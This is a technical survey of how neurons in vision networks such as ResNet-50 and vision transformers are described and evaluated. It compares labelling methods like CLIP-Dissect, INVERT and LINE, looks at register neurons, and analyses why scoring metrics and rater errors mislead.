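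The results also count against a sweeping version of the view. A label unrelated to its neuron should have an activation rate of around 1 per cent. If CLIP-Dissect's average of 57.9 per cent covers all the neurons in the layer, at least 47 per cent of its labels must have rates above 20 per cent. That would mean many neurons in ResNet-50's last hidden layer respond to something close to their label, even without filtering.

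### What the filter rejects

A low ratio does not show that a neuron lacks a concept, even in a convolutional network. If a neuron responds to outdoor scenes and more than half of the probe images are outdoors, the median is one of the high activations, and the ratio may be close to 1. The ratio can also be low for a very narrow concept. A single ImageNet class makes up 0.1 per cent of the validation images, so if a neuron responds to one class and has a steady, moderate activation on the other images, its 99th percentile is one of those moderate activations. The filter would reject both neurons, although each encodes a nameable concept.

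Output coordinates of a transformer add a more serious problem because they can be negative. These three neurons have activations that differ only by a constant:

| Median | 99th percentile | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 24 | passes |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 5.6 | fails |
| −0.5 | 1.8 | −3.6 | fails |

Every image has the same rank for all three neurons, and the differences between images are identical. Because the offset in the final layer normalisation is arbitrary, a network could have any of the three and make the same predictions, but only the first neuron would get a label.

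With raw activations, no neuron with a negative median can pass, because the ratio is negative if the 99th percentile is positive, and below 1 if the 99th percentile is also negative, since it is then closer to zero than the median. A positive median very close to zero makes the ratio very large, whether or not the neuron responds to anything in particular. For activations that follow a bell curve, the 99th percentile is 2.33 standard deviations above the median, so the ratio exceeds 10 whenever the median lies between zero and about 0.26 standard deviations, even if the activations are random noise.

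Hidden units after the GELU, which Ji and colleagues did not test, would do even worse, because a unit that is off for most images has a slightly negative median activation. A perfect detector of dog fur with a median of −0.05 and a 99th percentile of 3 would have a ratio of −60.

The diagram of SIEVE mentions normalised activations, but the paper gives no formula for normalising them. If the researchers rescaled each neuron's activations to run from 0 to 1, adding a constant to the activations would no longer change the ratio. But a neuron with a symmetrical distribution would then have a median of 0.5 and a ratio of at most 2, so it would always fail. Neurons whose concept lies at the negative end would also tend to fail.

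Ji and colleagues report that the average activation rate stayed between 85.6 and 86.3 per cent as they varied the threshold from 4 to 12. They ran this check only on ResNet-50, so it does not show whether the transformer is equally insensitive to the threshold. A better measure for signed coordinates would be the distance from the median to the 99th percentile, divided by the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Adding a constant to every value does not change this ratio, and a bell curve gives about 1.7, a natural baseline. Repeating the calculation with the signs flipped would check the negative end.

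### How well people predict a unit's activations

Researchers can also test whether people understand a unit well enough to predict its activations, without asking them to put the concept into words. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran such a test on nine networks, including two vision transformers, one trained on ImageNet and the other with CLIP's method. They chose 84 random units from each network, taking those in the transformers from the MLP blocks.

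In each trial, a participant studied nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. The participant then saw two new images, one from each extreme, and had to pick the one that activated the unit more. Random guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time. Thirty people did the task for each unit, and the researchers excluded participants who failed attention checks.

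People were right about 80 per cent of the time on average, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. The transformers did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014. In the transformer trained with CLIP's method, units in later layers were clearly easier to predict than those in earlier layers. If most units had no recognisable pattern even in their extreme activations, the average would have been much closer to 50 per cent.

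However, the researchers had made the task as easy as they could. They repeated it with less extreme images for two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and a ResNet trained with CLIP's method, but not for the transformers. Accuracy fell sharply when the new images came from around the 99th percentile of activations, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th. How well people predicted a unit on the easy task did not reliably indicate how well they would predict it on the harder versions. People had therefore learned what a unit's extreme images looked like, but could predict little about its behaviour on other images. This is what one would expect if a label is often true on the weak reading and false on the strong one.

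Some of the 80 per cent also comes from a shortcut. A participant can notice that one of the new pictures resembles the least-activating images and choose the other. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by replacing the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's range. These reveal almost nothing about what activates the unit, so participants should have been guessing.

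| Network | Accuracy in the original task | Accuracy with uninformative images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26 points |

Participants scored significantly above 50 per cent in both uninformative conditions. Relative to these baselines, they learned slightly more from the transformer's strongly activating images than from ResNet-50's, which reverses the original ranking. This does not support the idea that transformer units are especially likely to lack a concept. Accuracy rose by more than 20 points when participants could use the strongly activating images, which shows that these images are informative about the units of both networks.

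### Units that score near chance

An average of 80 per cent could hide a minority of units that nobody can predict. Testing enough units with people would be very expensive, so in 2024 Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the task. Their program uses DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of how similar two images look. For each of the two new images, it calculates

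Δ = average similarity to the strongly activating images − average similarity to the least activating images

The program then converts the difference between the two values of Δ into a probability of choosing correctly, and averages this probability over 20 trials. This score had a correlation of 0.80 with people's accuracy on individual units, and noise in the human data limits the correlation to about 0.82. The researchers also used the program to select the easiest and hardest untested units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and results from new participants confirmed its predictions.

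Zimmermann and colleagues ran the program on more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Each network's average score was between about 0.80 and 0.91. In the networks whose units varied most, the scores formed two groups, one near the usual average and the other only slightly above 0.5. They call the units in the lower group mostly uninterpretable and suggest that such units explain most of the differences between networks. These results are the best large-scale evidence that some units lack a recognisable theme.

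For vision transformers, the automated study covered what it describes as linear layers in the attention heads, so its results may not apply to the hidden MLP units and output coordinates that researchers usually label. The program also depends on visual similarity, so a unit would score near chance if its top images shared a property that DreamSim does not detect and most people do not notice. A unit that responds equally to dogs, clocks and bridges could also score low, although someone could describe it with a list.

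Two further results suggest that complexity may explain some of the low scores. Wider layers tended to have higher scores, which fits the idea that units mix concepts when a layer has too few units. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 from scratch, the average score peaked after the first pass through the training data and then declined as classification improved. They suggest that the network first learns detectors for colours and simple shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, the later units still have a function but are harder to describe.

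A high score does not prove that a unit has learned a concept either. People could predict units in the untrained ResNet-50 better than chance, apparently because those units depended heavily on colour.

### Register neurons

Failed labels and low scores do not establish what a neuron does. Researchers do know that register neurons in a vision transformer create the patch tokens with unusually large norms that tend to appear in uniform areas such as plain backgrounds.

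The oversized tokens hold information about the whole image and have lost most of the information about their own patch. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) showed that training a network with a few extra tokens, called registers, removes the oversized patch tokens. In DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, all the unusually long vectors moved from the patches to the registers. The network evidently needs such tokens, though not at any particular place in the image.

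*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* looked for the register neurons in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, an open version of CLIP's image network. The oversized tokens first appeared after the MLP block of layer 6. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, fewer than ten of that block's 3,072 hidden units were consistently very active at those tokens. The units the researchers mapped were active at every oversized token in an image.

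To test whether these neurons cause the oversized tokens, the researchers chose an arbitrary patch, copied each register neuron's highest activation to it, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The oversized token moved to that patch, and the researchers could also arrange several oversized tokens in the shape of a heart. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect.

Setting register neurons to zero reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20 per cent. When the researchers instead moved the neurons' activations to an extra token outside the image, accuracy stayed at 71.3 per cent. The network therefore depends on these neurons, although no object, texture or colour describes what they do. The paper concludes that "not all neurons have a feature-related role".

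A describer could still produce a plausible label for one of these neurons. The oversized tokens appear mostly in uniform areas, so the neuron's activation map might highlight sky or a blank wall, and "plain background" could score above chance. That label would be partly right about where the neuron is active but wrong about what it does. Only the intervention reveals the error, because the neuron has the same effect when researchers activate it on a patch showing a detailed object. A description of its function, such as "creates a token that stores information about the whole image", is short and accurate, but an image generator can't draw it for a test.

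The paper cites other researchers' finding that some very large activations in vision transformers act as constant biases for the attention layers, so they carry no information about a particular image. It also cites a finding that some other activations in neural networks indicate that a feature is absent. Those activations could still have a name, such as "no dog", but most describers would miss it.

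Register neurons are rare, since ten neurons are 0.03 per cent of the 36,864 hidden units in a network of this size. The researchers found similar ones in DINOv2. Register neurons show that a neuron can be important without encoding a visual concept, but they are too few to explain the large share of labels that fail.

### Why a failed search is not proof

The main reply to this view is that failing to find a concept doesn't prove there is none. Each search covers only some possible descriptions. SIEVE, for example, considers only words on its list that CLIP associates with crops from 20 images. Zimmermann and colleagues concede it is theoretically possible that the units they tested are already interpretable and that researchers haven't yet found the best way to explain them, but point out that they used the two best and most widely used methods available. Better describers have also found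 good labels for some neurons on which earlier ones failed.

A describer's failure to find a concept is some evidence that the neuron has none, and this evidence is stronger if the describer usually succeeds on neurons that have one. Suppose that 20 per cent of neurons have no nameable concept, and that a describer finds the concept in 80 per cent of the neurons that have one. Among 100 neurons, it fails on all 20 without a concept and on 16 of the other 80. A failure therefore raises the probability that the neuron has no concept from 20 per cent to 20 ÷ 36, or about 56 per cent. If a second describer with the same success rate also fails, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the probability rises to about 86 per cent.

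Real describers make correlated errors, because most start from the same top-activating images, several use CLIP, and most ignore negative activations. If the second describer misses exactly the same neurons as the first, the probability stays at 56 per cent. A failure by people who can run their own experiments on the neuron should therefore carry more weight than agreement between similar describers, which is weak evidence.

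The case for register neurons is stronger because it rests on a causal test rather than a failed search for a concept. The researchers identified what the neurons do, predicted what would happen if they moved the activations, and confirmed the prediction. Ji and colleagues report a causal test only for neurons that do have a concept, not for those that SIEVE's filter rejects. In ResNet-50, for example, removing a neuron that responds to cats' eyes reduced accuracy mainly for cats and their relatives. They do not say how many neurons the filter rejects.

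## The view that the describer missed the concept

A describer's failure to find a fitting label is weak evidence that a neuron has no nameable concept, and it stops being evidence once another describer succeeds. Zaigrajew and colleagues show a neuron in the transformer DINOv3 that CLIP-Dissect labelled "rental", with an AUC of 0.63, not far above chance. INVERT labelled the same neuron "leporid" (the family of rabbits and hares), with an AUC of 0.97, and LINE labelled it "hare", with an AUC of 0.99. Someone who saw only the CLIP-Dissect label might have wrongly concluded that the neuron encodes nothing nameable.

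On this view, most failed descriptions are like "rental", in that the describer missed the neuron's concept. One good description is enough to show that an earlier describer was at fault, so the dispute is about what counts as a good description.

### Four describers on the same neurons

The best evidence for this view comes from Zaigrajew and colleagues' comparison of four describers. LINE had an average AUC of 0.94 on both ViT-B/16 and DINOv3, and none of the others exceeded 0.79. LINE's lead over each of the others was statistically significant on both transformers in neuron-by-neuron comparisons (p < 0.0001).

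The spread of the scores matters as much as the averages. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each describer's MAD, with an estimate of how many of its labels scored below zero. The estimates assume the scores follow a bell curve.

| Describer | MAD on ViT-B/16 | Below zero | MAD on DINOv3 | Below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.60 ± 0.84 | 24% | 0.47 ± 0.92 | 30% |
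| CLIP-Dissect | 1.00 ± 0.89 | 13% | 1.12 ± 1.06 | 15% |
| INVERT | 1.05 ± 0.70 | 7% | 0.95 ± 0.73 | 10% |
| LINE | 2.12 ± 0.54 | under 1% | 2.05 ± 0.68 | under 1% |

If the estimates are roughly right, LINE found a label with a positive score for nearly every neuron whose label from an older describer had a negative score. In that case, a negative score for a CLIP-Dissect label is poor evidence that the neuron has no concept.

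The older describers also fell further behind LINE on transformers. The best of them trailed LINE's AUC by 0.07 and 0.09 on the two ResNets trained on ImageNet, by 0.15 on ViT-B/16 and by 0.18 on DINOv3. The best older describer's MAD score was about 70 per cent of LINE's on those ResNets and about half of LINE's on the transformers. Much of the apparent difficulty of describing transformer neurons therefore comes from the describers.

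However, better labels do not close the whole gap. LINE's MAD on ViT-B/16 was still less than half its MAD on ResNet-50. Either the transformer's neurons respond less distinctly to any single concept, or LINE also misses some of their concepts.

LINE is slow, which helps explain why researchers still use weaker describers. It took more than six minutes per neuron on ViT-B/16, mostly because it had to generate images. At that speed, one GPU would need over five months to label the network's 36,864 hidden units.

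### Missing words and poor choices

A describer that chooses from a fixed list fails if the list lacks the right word. Zaigrajew and colleagues noticed that *CoSy* had added the class names of ImageNet and Places365 to the lists of CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, which raised both methods' scores. They used the original lists in their own comparison. INVERT's AUC on ViT-B/16 was 0.89 in *CoSy* and 0.79 in the later study, but the studies also used different neurons, so the lists may not explain the whole difference.

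LINE's winning label was not an ImageNet class name for a quarter of neurons on average, and for 44 per cent in one of the networks. The researchers then tested 50 neurons per network with only a random tenth of the 1,000 class names. The share of new labels rose to as much as 58 per cent, and LINE's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.89 on ViT-B/16 and from 0.93 to 0.87 on DINOv3. Removing the other names reduced AUC only modestly because LINE replaced some of them with labels of its own.

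Another test by Zaigrajew and colleagues suggests that missing words are not the main problem, although these figures might imply that they are. They ran a version of LINE that proposes no new labels and returns the best class name on its starting scoreboard.

| Method | ViT-B/16, AUC | ViT-B/16, MAD | DINOv3, AUC | DINOv3, MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INVERT | 0.79 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| LINE, class names only | 0.90 | 1.82 | 0.88 | 1.69 |
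| LINE, all steps | 0.94 | 2.12 | 0.94 | 2.05 |

On ViT-B/16, LINE led INVERT by 0.15, and 0.11 of that lead existed before LINE proposed any new labels. On DINOv3, 0.12 of the 0.18 lead did. INVERT also had the class names, so most of its shortfall came from choosing a label when its list contained better ones. The label "rental" was probably the same kind of error, since CLIP-Dissect's default list almost certainly includes "rabbit".

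### Labels that are too broad or too specific

INVERT's labels may have been worse partly because they were too broad. Many of the examples Zaigrajew and colleagues show are categories broader than ImageNet's classes, such as "antelope", "bird of prey" and "public transport".

A broad label can score poorly even when it is true of the images that activate the neuron. For one ViT-B/16 neuron, LINE returned "rhodesian ridgeback", with an AUC of 1.00. Its second-best label was "great dane", whose images had an average activation of 1.28. When LINE summarised its best labels as "breed dog", the average fell to −0.13. The neuron clearly responds to some dogs, yet pictures of dogs in general hardly activate it. Perhaps it responds to large, short-haired dogs, a category between a single breed and dogs in general that LINE didn't test.

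A label that is too broad lowers the score much more than one that is too narrow. Suppose a neuron responds only to terriers, and one in five dog pictures shows a terrier. The AUC for "dog" would be about 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The AUC for "Norfolk terrier" would be close to 1, although the label leaves out most of the images that activate the neuron. "Terrier" would also score close to 1, so the AUC doesn't show which of the two labels is better. A describer that chooses the narrowest available label will do well in this test, which may partly explain LINE's high scores.

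### Cropping and a bug in the code

Some describers crop each image to the region where the neuron is most active, so that the rest of the scene doesn't affect the description. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* criticises FALCON, an earlier describer, for relying on crops alone, because a crop can show an object such as a wheel but not a scene such as a street. The paper's own method, Describe-and-Dissect, therefore uses both crops and whole images.

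Zaigrajew and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They attribute Describe-and-Dissect's low scores to crops, since an odd fragment gives the captioning model little to recognise and leads to vague labels such as "various perched creatures". Describe-and-Dissect also did consistently worse than the other methods in early layers, where crops should help most because neurons there tend to respond to colours and textures.

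On the two transformers, Describe-and-Dissect was also affected by the bug in its cropping code, so its AUCs of 0.64 and 0.62 are not reliable evidence about the method, and are even weaker evidence about the neurons. The researchers do not expect fixing the bug to close the gap with LINE, because the AUC was still only 0.77 to 0.85 on ResNets, where the bug has no effect. That is a reasonable guess, but these results don't show how much of the drop on transformers came from the bug.

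A researcher who finds that a describer works on ResNets but fails on a transformer should check the code before drawing conclusions about the network. A simple test is to run the describer on the transformer's output neurons. If it gets most of the class names wrong, the describer is faulty.

### Labels for the rest of the activation range

Even a describer with the right vocabulary and working code may fail because it looks for one label for the top-activating images. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) object in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that these images account for very little of what a neuron does.

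They measured this in ResNet-50, a convolutional network. They set one channel at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the share of the total change that came from the images with the highest activations.

| Images included | All layers | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
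| Top 2 per cent | 10% | 14% |
| Top 10 per cent | 31% | 39% |
| Top half | 77% | 85% |

MILAN uses the top 15 images and CLIP-Dissect's default measure uses about the top 100. Each of the top 15 images matters almost nine times as much as an average image, but there are too few of them to make up much of the total. These numbers do not apply directly to a transformer's output coordinates, where zero is an arbitrary value, so a researcher would have to replace the coordinate with a more typical value, such as its mean.

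The images that activate a neuron more weakly can also have a different theme from the top images. In the last block of ResNet-50, channel 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. A describer that uses only the top images will never mention the dogs, and the description "skiing" will explain little of the channel's behaviour on ordinary photographs.

One remedy is to label each part of the range separately. It builds on Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, who replaced Network Dissection's single concepts with logical formulas. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, sort a neuron's non-zero activations into clusters, from lowest to highest, and look for the best formula in each one. For a cluster that runs from τ₁ to τ₂, the score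 of a formula L is

IoU(L, τ₁, τ₂) = Σ |M ∩ S| ÷ Σ |M ∪ S|

where M is the set of positions with an activation between τ₁ and τ₂, S is the set of positions where L is true, and the sums run over all images. For channel 136, the method could return a formula about snow for the highest cluster and one about dogs for a lower cluster.

La Rosa and colleagues warn that a longer formula can raise the IoU artificially, so they also calculate other scores. Two of these, the share of S that lies inside M and the share of M that lies inside S, correspond to precision and recall within the cluster. On a transformer, the method would have the same difficulties with activation maps as Network Dissection. Its one advantage would be for output coordinates, where a cluster of strongly negative activations would get its own label.

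Oikarinen and Weng instead describe the whole range with one weighted sum, which they call a linear explanation:

s(x) = w₁ P(c₁ | x) + w₂ P(c₂ | x) + …

Here s(x) is the predicted activation on image x, and P(c | x) is the probability that the image shows concept c. The probabilities come from human labels or from SigLIP, which the researchers first calibrate against ImageNet's labels. An explanation of channel 136 begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled.

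The program finds the concepts and weights in four steps:

1. Set aside 20 per cent of the probe images for the final test and 10 per cent for validation.
2. On the rest, find weights that make the squared difference between predicted and actual activations small, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
3. Build a short list of concepts. At each step, try the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights and add the one that improves the prediction most. Stop at ten concepts, or earlier if the improvement is too small.
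4. Fit the weights of the chosen concepts again without the penalty.

The formula allows negative weights, so it is well suited to a transformer's output coordinates. Suppose a coordinate follows 2 × P(dog) − 1.5 × P(snow). A dog on grass, with P(dog) = 0.9 and no snow, gives 1.8. The same dog in snow, with P(snow) = 0.9, gives 0.45, and an empty field of snow gives −1.35. The label "dog" alone would not explain the difference between the two dog images. To find such a formula, a researcher would need to rank the concepts in step 3 by the absolute value of their weights. Subtracting the coordinate's average first would also help, because the formula has no constant term.

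Zaigrajew and colleagues' results on transformers suggest that combining several labels helps, but only a little. They joined LINE's three best labels with "AND" and scored the result as one description. The correlation with the neuron's activations over the whole dataset rose from 0.026 to 0.036 on ViT-B/16 and from 0.032 to 0.047 on DINOv3. The AUC rose from 0.94 to 0.95 on ViT-B/16 but fell from 0.94 to 0.92 on DINOv3. They kept the single label as their main method because the longer descriptions could be too complicated or consist of synonyms.

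### Contrasting images

Top-activating images can also mislead a describer when two things often appear together. If a neuron responds to spider webs, most of its top images will contain a spider too. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) address this by showing the describer similar images that do not activate the neuron. They tested channels of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 and sparse-autoencoder features from CLIP's vision transformers, so the results do not cover single transformer neurons.

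The method takes a unit's 30 top-activating images and pairs each one with the most similar image whose activation is below the unit's average. CLIP supplies the measure of similarity. For a unit that responds to webs, the partner might show a spider without a web. With u for CLIP's vector of the activating image and v for that of its partner, both of length 1, the program computes

u − γ (u · v) v

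The subtraction removes what the two images have in common. At γ = 1 it removes everything in u that points in the direction of v, and at γ = 0 it removes nothing. The program adds up the results, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and returns the label whose CLIP vector fits the sum best.

Bouanani and colleagues tested the labels on the 200 units with the highest average activation in each of four sets. The table gives the average activation on images generated from the label, as a percentage of the unit's highest activation on any probe image. All methods chose labels from the same list of class names. The new method extends SemanticLens, which uses no contrasting images.

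| Method | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | CLIP transformer, top-k features | CLIP transformer, standard features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 28.2 | 35.3 | 50.4 | 29.0 |
| Linear Explanations | 31.0 | 34.6 | 53.7 | 29.2 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 31.1 | 36.2 | 53.2 | 33.4 |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection (γ = 1) | 34.4 | 37.1 | 57.2 | 34.7 |

The contrasting method scored highest on every set, but on ResNet-101 and the standard features it led CLIP-Dissect by only about one point, less than the standard error of either score. The lead was significant when the researchers pooled all the units.

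Linear Explanations had the highest correlation over the whole range of activations on all four sets. On the top-k features it reached 0.34, compared with 0.30 for the contrasting method. Bouanani and colleagues point out that Linear Explanations has an advantage here because it fits the entire range, while the contrasting method concentrates on strong activations. This comparison used one label per unit from each method, so it did not test the full weighted sums.

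Subtracting too much also causes errors. One sparse feature responded to elephants, and the contrasting images showed other animals from the same habitat. The subtraction removed most of the information about animals from the vectors, and the program returned "elephant tree", which is a plant. With γ = 0.5, it returned "african elephant".

Contrasting images also help a describer that writes its own labels. The researchers asked vision-language models for three labels for each of 200 sparse features. When the models saw only the top images, the 600 labels included 390 different ones. Adding contrasting images raised that number to 529, and the labels usually predicted the features' activations better.

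### What a high score after a search can show

The main reply to this view is that a describer that tries enough labels will find one that scores well, whatever the neuron does. MILAN's labels on ViT-B/16 scored close to chance on average, with a mean MAD of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.76. If the scores of unrelated labels vary this much and follow a bell curve, the best of 20 such labels would score about 1.5, and the best of 1,000 about 2.6. LINE screens 1,000 class names on photographs and then tests about 20 labels on generated images. Its average MAD of 2.12 lies between these two scores.

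This comparison is rough because the two studies used different neurons and MILAN's labels are unusually vague. It also doesn't show that LINE's labels are wrong. *CoSy* tests each label on a separate set of images, so luck with LINE's five pictures cannot explain the high scores, and pictures of hares do activate the "hare" neuron. But some concept will always activate a neuron more than others, and its score may be high even if the neuron doesn't represent that concept in particular. A researcher could measure how high such scores get by running LINE on random directions in the same layer, then compare them with the scores for single neurons.

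A label can pass the test without fully describing the neuron, as two labels for another ViT-B/16 neuron show. LINE labelled it "killer whale", with an AUC of 0.95 and an average activation of 0.93. The runner-up was "fig", with an average activation of 0.91, and CLIP-Dissect's label, "figs", had an AUC of 1.00. The neuron may respond to two unrelated things, or to something that pictures of whales and figs share.

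A search therefore needs a check that doesn't depend on the same tools. Oikarinen and Weng argue that one model should help write a description and a different one should test it, because two copies of the same model can make the same mistakes. They use one version of SigLIP to choose the concepts and another to test them on held-out images. LINE and *CoSy* both rely on Stable Diffusion XL. With a different generator, LINE's scores fell but stayed above those of the older describers. On the correlation score, which uses no generated images, its lead over INVERT on ViT-B/16 almost disappeared (0.026 against 0.023).

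Zaigrajew and colleagues also tried a more direct check on ResNet-50. They took photographs that showed the labelled object, used an image editor to remove it, and measured the activation again. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activations of two channels to almost zero. In other photographs, the editor failed to remove the object or changed something else. It also sometimes changed the image's resolution, which could lower the activation by itself. Removing an unrelated object from the same photographs would show how much of the drop came from the editing. The same experiment would work on a transformer, and would be a better test of "hare" than generating more pictures of hares.

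## The view that the test is at fault

A correct description can get a low score because the test is faulty. The image generator may draw the wrong thing, or raters may mislabel photographs. The test may also give any rare concept a low score, however well the description fits. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, describe a similar problem for sparse-autoencoder features in language models. Researchers usually have a model write a one-sentence explanation of a feature, then measure how well a language model can use that explanation to predict the feature's activations. Paulo and Belrose object that this makes it hard to separate how interpretable the feature is from how well the explanation and the test worked.

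### Sanity tests for the scores

The most systematic criticism comes from Oikarinen and colleagues, who rewrote the evaluations in 19 studies in a common form. One list holds the neuron's activation on each probe image, and another records how far the described concept is present in each image. The score is a function of the two lists. Each evaluator has to choose that function, the source of the concept values (such as raters, existing labels or another model), the probe set, and whether each value covers a whole image or a single pixel. The common form let Oikarinen and colleagues change the function while keeping everything else the same.

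The common form also shows why judging top-activating images measures only recall. The calculation doesn't use labels for images outside the top group, so the score would be the same whether none or all of those images showed the concept.

Oikarinen and colleagues argue that a reliable score should be highest for the correct concept and lower for one that is too narrow or too broad. Their missing labels test removes each correct positive label with a probability of one half, which makes the concept too narrow. Their extra labels test adds positive labels to images that don't show the concept, which makes the concept too broad. A score that barely changes in these tests cannot distinguish a correct description from a poor one.

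Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on the 50 images of one class and 0 on the other 49,950 images in ImageNet's validation set. The table gives each score for the correct labels, for half of them, and for the correct labels plus 50 extra labels on random images.

| Score | Correct labels | Half missing | 50 extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| AUC (half credit for ties) | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.75 |
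| Difference between mean activations | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.50 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

AUC and the difference in means hardly change when half the labels are missing, because the 25 unlabelled images are few compared with the almost 50,000 others. This insensitivity makes both scores suitable for generated images, but it also prevents them from detecting a description that is too narrow.

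The researchers tried 18 scores on output neurons, hidden neurons and linear probes (directions trained to detect a known concept), in both vision and language models. Only five passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1, and AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over all activation thresholds. Recall, AUC and MAD were among those that failed.

Correlation passes only if the researcher calculates it on a fair sample of images. To save work, some studies use a few top-activating images and a few random ones. In the example above, five random images would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of including any of the 50 extra labels, so the score would almost never fall. Chiaburu and colleagues sampled images in this way. The automated test behind the GPT-2 XL descriptions that Huang and colleagues audited sampled text in the same way, which may partly explain why high-scoring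 descriptions had low precision.

These results support only part of the view. Recall, AUC, MAD and the sampled correlation fail because they are too lenient, which can explain why a poor description scores well but not why a correct one scores badly. The researchers also present the two tests as a minimum requirement. A score can pass both and still be misleading, as correlation is when the concept is rare or the labels contain errors.

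### The cost of looking beyond the top images

Correlation needs a label for every probe image. One rating of one image costs $0.004 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, so three ratings for each of 50,000 images cost $600 for one description of one neuron. *Beyond Top Activations*, the 2026 version of *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, reduces this to $2.16.

The saving comes partly from showing raters only 180 images. Choosing them at random would not work. For a concept in one image out of a thousand, 180 random images would contain no example at all in about 84 per cent of cases. The researchers therefore use importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. The best choice would draw each image in proportion to

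|āᵢ × c̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ and c̄ᵢ are the activation and the concept label after standardisation, which gives each list a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Nobody has the labels before the study, so SigLIP supplies estimates of them. Four-fifths of the draws follow these estimates and one-fifth are uniformly random, which ensures that every image has some chance of selection. Each image then counts in the average with the weight

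weight = chance under random sampling ÷ actual chance

An image that SigLIP's estimates would almost never select has a weight of 5, because only the random fifth of the draws can include it. An image that is drawn 100 times as often as it would be under random sampling has a weight of 0.01.

*Beyond Top Activations* reports that importance sampling reaches the same accuracy with about one-thirteenth as many images, but the gain depends on how well SigLIP detects a neuron's concept. In a simulation with 2,048 neurons, importance sampling cut the error in the estimated correlation from 68 to 9 per cent for the 1,059 neurons whose concepts SigLIP detected almost perfectly. For the 217 neurons where SigLIP was close to guessing, the paper's appendix gives an error of 27 per cent with either method.

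### How rater errors swamp a rare concept

Raters received five cents for each page of 15 images and spent about one second on each image. All were in the United States and had more than 10,000 approved tasks. *Beyond Top Activations* estimates that they were still wrong about 23 per cent of the time.

If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images and one rater labels each image, an error rate of 23 per cent would produce about 11,500 false positives and fewer than 40 true positives. A majority vote of three raters lowers the error rate to about 13 per cent, if their errors are independent. That still leaves about 6,500 false positives and 44 true ones.

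To see what this does to the score, take a perfect neuron, one that is equally active on every image with the concept and silent on all others. With an error rate e, a share p of images that show the concept, and a share q that receive a positive label, its correlation with the labels is

r = (1 − 2e) × √(p(1 − p)) ÷ √(q(1 − q))

For e = 0.13 and p = 0.001, q is about 0.13 and r is 0.07, so a flawless description would score 0.07 instead of 1. With the same raters, it would score 0.74 if half of all images showed the concept. This is the best evidence that a correct description can fail the test, especially for narrow concepts such as single dog breeds.

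Importance sampling reduces the number of ordinary images that raters see, but each one then counts for more. Given the weights above, one false positive on an ordinary image can count as much as 500 true positives on images that the program selects very often.

The study therefore replaces the majority vote with a Bayesian estimate. It begins with a prior probability π that the concept is present, and updates it with the ratings:

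P(present | ratings) = L₁π ÷ (L₁π + L₀(1 − π))

L₁ is the probability of getting these ratings if the concept is present, and L₀ is the probability of getting them if it is absent. The prior can be 5 per cent for every image, or SigLIP can supply a different one for each image. The table shows the resulting estimates for three raters who are each wrong 23 per cent of the time.

| Raters who saw the concept | Majority vote | 5% prior | 50% prior from SigLIP | 0.1% prior from SigLIP |
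|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.003 |
| 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.23 | under 0.001 |
| 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.03 | under 0.001 |

With a 5 per cent prior, two votes out of three are weak evidence, so most of the false positives disappear. A prior from SigLIP makes the result a mixture of human and machine judgement, and it can outweigh the raters' votes. If SigLIP gives a probability of 0.1 per cent, the estimate is only 4 per cent even when all three raters saw the concept.

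To check the whole procedure, the researchers collected nine ratings per image for ten ResNet-50 neurons and used ImageNet's labels as the correct answers. They found that the two techniques together cut the cost of evaluating 1,000 descriptions about 40-fold, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160. At the size they chose for the main study, they expected the estimated correlation to be off by about 20 per cent when they used SigLIP's prior and 25 per cent when they used a uniform one.

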